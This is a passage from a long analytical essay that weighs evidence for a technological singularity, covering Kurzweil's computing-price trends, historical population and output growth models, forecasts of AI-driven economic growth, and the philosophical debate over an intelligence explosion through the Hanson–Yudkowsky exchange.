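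According to Modis, Kurzweil admits that his exponentials will eventually turn into S-curves, but dismisses the point because he expects this to happen only after the singularity. The dispute is therefore about whether computing will level off after 2045, as Kurzweil's argument requires, or sooner, such as in the 2030s.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The ceiling is hard to estimate from the data collected so far because S-curves and exponentials are close early on. If a quantity has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the S-curve's value by a fraction f/(1 − f). The table below applies this to different possible ceilings. For the last column, I assume that the quantity has been doubling every 16 months, roughly the pace implied by Kurzweil's 11,200-fold figure.

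| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Gap from the exponential today | Years until halfway to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 4 |
| 100 | 1% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 27 |

A ceiling on computing per dollar of 1,000 times today's level would stop Kurzweil's trend well before 2045, while a ceiling of a million times would leave it plenty of room. To tell which ceiling applies, we would have to measure computing per dollar to within about 0.1%, and the underlying trend would have to be equally smooth. Two reasonable people's figures for a given year could easily differ by a factor of two, depending on which machine they chose to include.

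Modis's own work illustrates the difficulty. He fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and got a ceiling of about 9 billion. When he fitted one to the years 0 to 2000, using points fifty years apart, he got 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. (He also describes population as having reached 23% of that second ceiling, which can't be right, since six billion is about 0.3% of it. If the percentage is correct, the ceiling is about 26 billion, still nearly three times the other estimate.)

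His forecast for Moore's law was wrong in the same way. In 2012 he expected three more generations of chips and a total increase of less than eightfold. The Intel processor he used as his latest example had 3.1 billion transistors, so his forecast implied a ceiling of under 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, has 80 billion.

### Testing extrapolation on the past

Extrapolation can still be useful, and researchers can test it by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend to the early part of a record and comparing its forecast for the later part with what happened. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting rules this way in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production records for 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units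 ever made doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

The two rules performed similarly because production tended to grow exponentially, which makes them hard to tell apart. But their implications differ. If cumulative production drives costs down, the price of computing will keep falling quickly only as long as the industry keeps expanding quickly, and a trend based on calendar time could break when spending slows.

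Nagy and colleagues also found that the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. Forecasting twice as far ahead therefore made the logarithmic error roughly four times as large.

Farmer and François Lafond went further in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), with data on 53 technologies. They treated cost as a random walk on a logarithmic scale, with a steady downward drift plus a random shock each year. In the simplest version of their model, someone who has m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead should expect an error proportional to

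√(τ + τ²/m)

In the model, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, or average rate of change. With 20 years of data, a forecast 40 years ahead has a typical error more than four times as large as one 5 years ahead. In tests on the historical records, forecast errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution, so forecasters can use the model to work out how wide their margins of error should be. Kurzweil gives single years without such margins. Most of the records cover only a few decades, so the tests provide little evidence about forecasts as long as his 2005 prediction for 2045.

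Kurzweil's 2001 formula implies that computing per dollar would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but his 2024 book reports a rise of 11,200-fold, roughly a twentieth as much. That is still very fast, and a sceptic who expected computing to stall in 2005 would have been far more wrong than Kurzweil was. The reported rise works out to a doubling every 16 months, which is slower than the pace his formula gives for 2000. Growth no longer bends upward on a logarithmic scale, and the 2024 book describes its own logarithmic chart as "a roughly straight line".

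If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, rather than doubling ever faster as in the 2001 formula, it will reach the level the formula gave for 2045 in about 2066. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". Higher spending or more efficient software could make up some of the difference, but the date would then no longer follow from the trend in computing per dollar.

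### Cheaper computing and more capable AI

Current hardware allows a rough check on the predicted level of computing power as well as the trend. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999. Its peak speed is around 200 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations per second. That matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and the bottom of the range that Kurzweil gave in 2006. It is about 1/200 of the 2 × 10^16 that Kurzweil's formula gave for late 2023. If computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months, it would take another ten years to reach that figure.

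The pace may be slower for the chips that matter most, those used for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI hardware was improving by about 30% a year, which means it doubles about every two and a half years. Such estimates vary with the chips, prices and type of arithmetic the researchers choose.

The computing used to train leading AI models has grown much faster, multiplying by four to five each year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch. By its estimates, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, a 25-fold increase in a little over two years. Hardware improving by 30% a year accounts for less than a fifth of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. In Kurzweil's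 model, N (spending on computing) has contributed much more than V (computing power per dollar), and spending can't multiply every year for decades.

Capability has not risen in proportion to computing either, at least on the measure researchers have studied most closely. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, measured how badly language models of different sizes predicted the next piece of a text. When the researchers used computing for training as efficiently as they could, the prediction error fell in proportion to the computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore reduced the error by about 11%, and halving the error would take about a million times as much.

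A small drop in prediction error can still make a large practical difference, for example if it takes a model from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding. But researchers have to measure the size of that difference on real tasks, because they can't infer it from Kurzweil's price curve, even if every point on the curve is correct.

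## Long-run growth of population and economic output

Records of population and economic output go back much further than records of computing, so researchers have used them to estimate the growth exponent p over thousands of years. The best-known attempt predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which gives an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might differ from fruit flies because people communicate. A population that cooperates is like a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger team may play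 better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, and fitted this formula to the data, where t is the year:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted historical estimates of world population to a curve that becomes infinite on that date. The curve corresponds to a p of about 2 in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, so the growth is hyperbolic. It typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. The paper also calculated that, using the figures available in their day, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300.

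Von Foerster and his co-authors can hardly have meant the exact day seriously, because their margin of error was five and a half years either way. Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The paper argued for population control, which at the time meant cutting the average family to just over two children.

The table sets the formula beside rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

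| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 check in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the doomsday it predicted.

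The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. The formula requires growth of 2.1% a year in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, had slowed to about 1.8% by 1980, and is now below 1%. The population had at first exceeded the formula's prediction, which hid this slowdown for about fifteen years.

Birth rates fell as incomes rose. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in the early 2020s. More children survived, more women went to school and took paid work, and contraception became easier to get. Higher output therefore no longer made the population grow faster.

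The date was also less certain than the good fit suggested. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, points out that with a slightly different exponent, a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) explained why population might have grown this way. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from what they invent because any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, describes how better technology in turn increased population. For most of history, it raised incomes only briefly, because population soon grew and consumed the gain.

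Suppose N people with technology A produce output Y = AN^α on a fixed amount of land. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the last. Output per person is AN^(α − 1). If population always grows until output per person falls back to subsistence, N^(1 − α) must rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

Kremer's second assumption is that technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people, cN. Combining the two gives:

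dN/dt = (c/(1 − α))N²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent von Foerster's team had found by fitting the data. The result depends on ideas not getting harder to find. If they do get harder to find, p falls below 2, but growth stays hyperbolic as long as p is above 1.

Kremer tested the theory on societies that had no contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions that started with more people had more advanced technology and denser populations by the time European ships reconnected them. This is better evidence than a curve through world totals because it compares separate runs of the same process. But there are only a handful of regions, and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

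Estimates of world population do not always fit Kremer's theory, which predicts faster growth from a larger starting population. In DeLong's (1998) figures, population more than tripled from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, then grew by only 56%, to 265 million, by the year 1000. Chance events such as plagues and the collapse of empires could explain the slowdown, and so could errors in the estimates, since nobody counted most of these people.

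### From population to economic output

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) modelled world output as a sequence of three exponential growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, rather than as a single accelerating curve. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry, so each new mode was about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If another mode followed and sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Output had grown a few hundred-fold during each earlier mode before the next one took over, which Hanson took as weak evidence that another could arrive within a century.

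Hanson's suggestion is weak because it extrapolates from only two transitions. The third mode, the industrial one, has also not fully appeared. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, while world output grows at about 3%. Hanson explains the gap by saying that the economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, but growth has not been moving towards 11.6% and was faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it is now.

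DeLong had no figures for world output before the nineteenth century, so he estimated them from population growth, using the relation between that growth and income per person that held from about 1850 to 1950. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series. Because the output curve for most of history is largely derived from population data, it provides little independent evidence of acceleration.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, again modelled growth as a single accelerating process in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), but added chance. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with output, while random shocks constantly push output up or down. Later growth starts from the resulting level, so the model produces a range of dates for infinite output. Fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, it gave a median date of 2047.

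Because his model included chance, Roodman could also measure how surprising each observation was, given those before it. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and slower in recent decades. With his fitted p of about 1.55, output growing at rate g would reach infinity in roughly 1/((p − 1)g) years. To reach infinity by 2047, output would have had to be growing at about 6.5% in 2019, twice the real rate. Starting from 3% moves the date to around 2080.

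Roodman took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, and he did not expect output to become infinite. He showed that adding exhaustible natural resources to the model can make output collapse instead of explode.

### Could AI workers restore the loop?

If falling birth rates broke the loop, AI might restore it. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the missing step was turning wealth into researchers, which AI could do because a company can buy computers much faster than a society can raise scientists. The SSC Podcast version (2019) carries the warning "very speculative" and credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, describe a narrower form of the same hypothesis, in which the loop runs within AI research.

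In the standard model of economic growth, output is Y = AK^α L^(1 − α), where A is the level of technology, K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is labour, and α is now about one third. Ten times as much capital with the same workers gives only about 2.15 times the output, because there are too few people to use it. If machines could do all the work, they would replace L too, and ten times the capital would give ten times the output. Reinvesting a fixed share of output could then sustain exponential growth even without new ideas. If the machines also did research, A would rise and the growth rate would increase.

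The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree that standard theory does not rule out double-digit growth from AI. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some predictions of such growth. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30% or more.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found three main reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's: AI workers could restore increasing returns to scale, their number could rise very quickly, and automating many jobs quickly would itself cause a large jump in output. They examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and thought most were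 unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence was unwarranted. The main economic objection concerns how broad that replacement would be.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that productivity in many services hardly improves. Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, gives the example of a haircut, which takes as long as it did a century ago. As other industries need fewer workers, a growing share of the workforce works in these services.

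In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied to AI the idea that when people need the outputs of different tasks together, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit total output. In the simplest case, every unit of output needs every task in fixed proportions, and workers move to whatever machines can't yet do. If machines take over tasks that used 2% of working time, output rises by about 2%, however fast or cheap the machines are. Automating half the work doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold.

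The same arithmetic gives some support to the optimists. If automation went from half of all work to 90% over thirty years, output would rise fivefold, or about 5.5% a year, even with no other progress. If machines took over the last few tasks, labour would no longer limit output.

Charles Jones now takes a position between the two extremes. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without lastingly raising the rate. Jones expects the remaining human tasks to delay AI's effects, possibly for decades, but thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if machines eventually do nearly all of them. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026.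 The company approached him after he had finished the article.)

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of a speed-up in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He considered two routes. In the first, consumers spend a growing share of their money on the products that improve fastest, so that these products come to dominate the economy. In the second, capital replaces labour so easily that adding more of it keeps raising growth. He used several indicators to test these:

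- whether spending shifts towards goods whose prices are falling fastest
- whether productivity growth is speeding up
- whether capital receives a rising share of national income
- whether capital goods are getting cheaper at an increasing rate
- whether the economy uses more capital per unit of output
- whether computers and software make up a growing share of capital
- whether wage growth is speeding up

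All but a couple of the tests failed. The clearest signs of a singularity were capital's rising share of income and information technology's growing share of the capital stock, but both were changing so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away if the trends continued. *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon*, an article reposted by C C (2018), stresses his finding that productivity growth had been weak for a long time.

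These tests can detect a gradual approach to a singularity, but they are less useful for detecting the kind Good described. If machines can't replace most workers until they reach some threshold, the indicators could stay flat until shortly before then. Nordhaus's original data also predate large language models, so the tests need repeating with newer figures.

Moll and Imas list the conditions that must all hold for double-digit economic growth soon. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Many people may prefer human carers or teachers, for example, which would leave part of the economy unautomated even if machines could do the work. Someone would also have to buy the output and invest in producing it, AI would have to automate research, and losses from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to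 stay limited.

### Quiggin and the demand for computation

On 19 October 2026, less than a month before von Foerster's date, the Australian economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near* under the title *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026). A discussion of AI and economic growth prompted the repost, because he realised he had already sketched the relevant analysis in 2005. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is always twenty years away.

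Quiggin accepted for the sake of argument that computing would keep getting cheaper, then asked what people would do with it. In his original review, *Singularity draft review* (signed John Q, 2005), he expressed this as the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

If the elasticity is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper. Computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth dwindles. If the elasticity is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth accelerates towards the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where he put technical progress at 4–5% a year for decades and then 70% a year from around 1990, once digital equipment took over. The economy keeps growing steadily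 at around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a narrow balance that economists call a knife-edge.

Decades of steady growth don't show that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, because growth could stay steady for a long time even if the elasticity is slightly higher. Suppose computing accounts for 3% of all spending and its price halves every two years. Its share would reach half in about fifty years if the elasticity is 1.2, or about ten if it is 2.

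Quiggin suggested one reason why the elasticity might stay close to 1. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step in quality eventually requires multiplying the computing power, so even exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady improvement. The language-model scaling laws have a similar shape. But small improvements can still be worth a lot of money, so the relation between computing power and quality doesn't determine the elasticity.

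Quiggin concluded in 2005 that the singularity was best considered science fiction, but he would not rule out very rapid growth. In a second repost, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the question to the companies now spending heavily on data centres. AI could grow until it takes over the economy, or it could transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others largely unaffected. In the second case, he expects investors to lose most of their money and the building boom to stop. In late November 2026 he found this outcome a little more plausible, but said that nobody could be sure.

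### What the growth figures show so far

The American economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025. Output per hour worked rose by roughly 2–3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the 1.5% or so typical between 2005 and 2019 but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000. AI may have contributed to the improvement, but one or two good years are common, and productivity figures are often revised. Building data centres also raises GDP directly, whether or not the AI systems in them make anyone more productive.

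China's economic growth has not accelerated either. *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026), an essay on a Chinese news site, puts it at 5.2% in 2023 and 5.0% in both 2024 and 2025, with forecasters expecting slightly less than 5% in 2026. The essay compares this with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their effect did appear in those statistics in the mid-1990s, so steady growth three or four years after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that AI will have little effect.

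Official forecasters expect little change. According to *AI's phony war?*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!, the US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve project growth below 2% a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs projects just over 2%. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and growth reaches 15% a year, a roughly sevenfold rise in about four years. Current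 figures are compatible with the modest scenario but don't yet rule out the extreme one, because most of its effects come later.

Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years. Even this would be a huge change, since an economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in fifteen years. At 16.6% a year, it would grow tenfold in the same period. Moll and Imas have bet money that growth in American output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

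## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

AI research might speed itself up even while the wider economy grows slowly, because the loop that Good described could run inside a few laboratories for some time before it affected national output. Since 2010, philosophers have mostly discussed that loop in the form David Chalmers gave it.

### Chalmers's premises

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers writes AI for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises:

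1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level. He allows centuries to reach human-level AI, decades more to surpass it and years more to reach AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a general lack of interest in building such machines.

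Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to get a more intelligent child, whereas engineers training a neural network can use more data or a better design.

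The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If the thesis holds, that AI+ can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and 73 such generations multiply intelligence a thousandfold. But if each gain is only half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the designers' level.

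Chalmers supports the thesis with one example, claiming that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person determined whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the example comes from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it provides little evidence about later generations. Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

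Thorstad clearly wins this exchange. But *Summary*, Harris's short account of Thorstad's paper, goes too far in requiring the thesis to be true at all times. Chalmers needs it to hold only until machines reach AI++. He had named the thesis as the most promising place to attack his argument. In *The singularity* (2012), his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the thesis.

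### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are warier and live further down. His main evidence is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year. Thorstad also cites medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

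The eighteenfold rise in research effort looks less damaging to the argument for an intelligence explosion when compared with the growth in transistor counts. At one doubling every two years, they doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If doubling the computing power let a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, its workforce would grow by 100% with each doubling, far more than the 14% needed.

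This also affects Thorstad's case against Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculates the speed of AI progress as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. He supposes that design effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. Growth is then hyperbolic, with p = 2. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom based the assumption about recalcitrance on Moore's law, which he took to have continued under roughly constant effort.

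Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold and concludes that recalcitrance went up, but by Bostrom's definition it went down. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the same amount of effort added far more transistors at the end than at the beginning. Putting the eighteenfold figure into Bostrom's equation lowers p from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's other objection, that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence, is much stronger.

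Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind answer Bloom and his colleagues more directly in *From AGI to ASI*. They point out that a company could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But the company would have to repeat that jump as research kept getting harder.

It also matters whether twenty copies do the work of twenty people. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, assume by default that they do in "Rebooting the Singularity" (2025), a reply to Thorstad and other recent critics. Copies might do less because they share the same blind spots, while a human team benefits from disagreement. But a company hiring a thousand people has to accept weaker candidates as it goes, whereas the thousandth copy of an excellent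 researcher is as good as the first.

### More computing, modest gains

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in "The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" (2022). In all five, exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear improvements in performance. Thorstad makes the same point with transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which hardly anyone believes.

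However, whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points above is expected to score a hundred. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio against a fixed opponent. But Chalmers still needs some scale on which intelligence and design ability rise together. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure that has grown exponentially. One candidate is the length of task that an AI system can complete, though a system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at designing AI.

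Defenders can also drop the claim that each machine becomes much more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to deny that these systems together would amount to superintelligence, even if none were more intelligent than a person.

This answer works for problems that researchers can divide up, but less well where the researchers' quality matters more than their number. A thousand weak chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that better hardware need not make machines proportionally more intelligent, but it leaves open whether a much larger workforce could keep the self-improvement loop going.

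### Intelligence as more than one quantity

In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", a 2017 essay for *Wired*, Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and cannot be ranked on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a calculator does arithmetic better than any person.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" the same year. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for certain problems and depends on a body, a culture and tools. In his view, self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation as a whole, which has made only steady scientific progress despite exponentially growing resources. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge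 and experience. Thorstad suggests this measure as one way to make claims about growing intelligence precise.

Chalmers anticipated the objection. His argument needs only an ability that helps a system create successors with more of it, and that tends to go along with other abilities people care about. Skill at AI research might be enough. Kelly's point therefore doesn't rule out the loop, but it makes the outcome less certain. A machine could become extraordinarily good at designing neural networks while improving much more slowly at medicine or politics.

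In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that present methods could sustain a loop of self-improvement. He accepts that many of the recent AI-generated proofs are correct and that some systems can improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems. But people set the objectives for such systems, and Klainerman asks what objective could have led to the discovery of calculus or quantum mechanics.

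An optimisation process can produce conceptual invention without aiming at it. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, and some of their descendants invented calculus. Whether training on human writing will also produce conceptual invention is still unknown.

Genewein and colleagues make the doubt more testable with a thought experiment. They imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but only on pre-Newtonian science, and think it very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity. If today's models can only recombine human concepts, individual systems might level off near human ability, though large groups of them could still go further.

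### Bottlenecks, physics and experiments

The bottlenecks that limit economic growth when machines can't do every task could also limit self-improvement. In Thorstad's example, speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm makes the whole run at most ten times faster. For AI research, the slow parts might include building chip factories and power stations, and evaluating new systems. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or go wrong if nobody can reliably tell whether a superhuman system is better than its predecessor.

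Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, and packing more of them into the same area makes overheating harder to avoid. These limits mean that growth must end somewhere, but not necessarily near human intelligence. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level thinking with far less power than a data centre uses.

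Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to measure the limit that experiments impose. In his simulation, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test next, and a more intelligent agent picks the most productive one more often. An agent that does so 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, can finish at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. The speed of the tests matters even more. An agent that always picked the most productive hypothesis took 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long.

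Luuk builds the ninefold ceiling into his definition of intelligence. His agents can't invent a faster test or design one experiment that rules out many hypotheses. But his more general point is sound, because even a brilliant biologist has to wait for cells to grow, which makes a sudden takeover of the physical sciences less plausible. Luuk accepts that trial and error is much faster in purely digital work. AI research is closer to that case, although large training runs can still take months.

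Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks comes from how much growth each side has in mind. Thorstad argues against sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He reasonably asks for strong evidence of anything so unusual. His criticism has become slightly milder. His 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported".

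Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish this strong hypothesis from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The tenfold limit in Thorstad's example would prevent an infinite explosion, but AI research running ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year. In its abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a rapid, safety-relevant rise in capability credible. Thorstad's objections to the strong hypothesis are more convincing than the arguments for it, but they don't make the weak one unlikely, because they mostly concern how long rapid growth could last.

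### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would pull ahead

In late 2008, Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both accepted that growth could become very fast, and Hanson already thought the world economy might one day double within weeks. They disagreed about whether one AI system could leave everyone else behind.

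Yudkowsky thought an AI's self-improvement could sustain itself. He compared it to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows if it causes slightly more. He thought a small team might find the insight that takes an AI past that point. In a 2008 book chapter that Luuk quotes, Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to follow in "weeks or less". He also pointed to human evolution, where a few changes to an ape's brain led to abilities that no other ape has.

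Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements, which competitors copy or buy. No company or country has ever outgrown the rest of the world combined by improving itself in isolation. He expected a capable AI to need a lot of detailed knowledge, and thought many projects sharing such knowledge would advance together.

Later events have favoured Hanson's view of competition over the scenario of a small team with a secret insight. Several companies have built leading AI models of similar ability, often only months apart. They used enormous amounts of money and computing power, and they borrowed heavily from one another's ideas. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, and OpenAI built on it.

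Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. Hanson praised Cyc, a project in which people had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984, while Yudkowsky thought an AI's basic design mattered more than its stored facts. General learning methods overtook Cyc, and a single language model can now write programs, translate and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without studying human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that success at a board game is weak evidence about AI in general.

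Neither man foresaw how much computing power the successful approach would use. Their main disagreement remains open, because companies have advanced together while people were still directing most of the research, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once people no longer were.

### From invention to use

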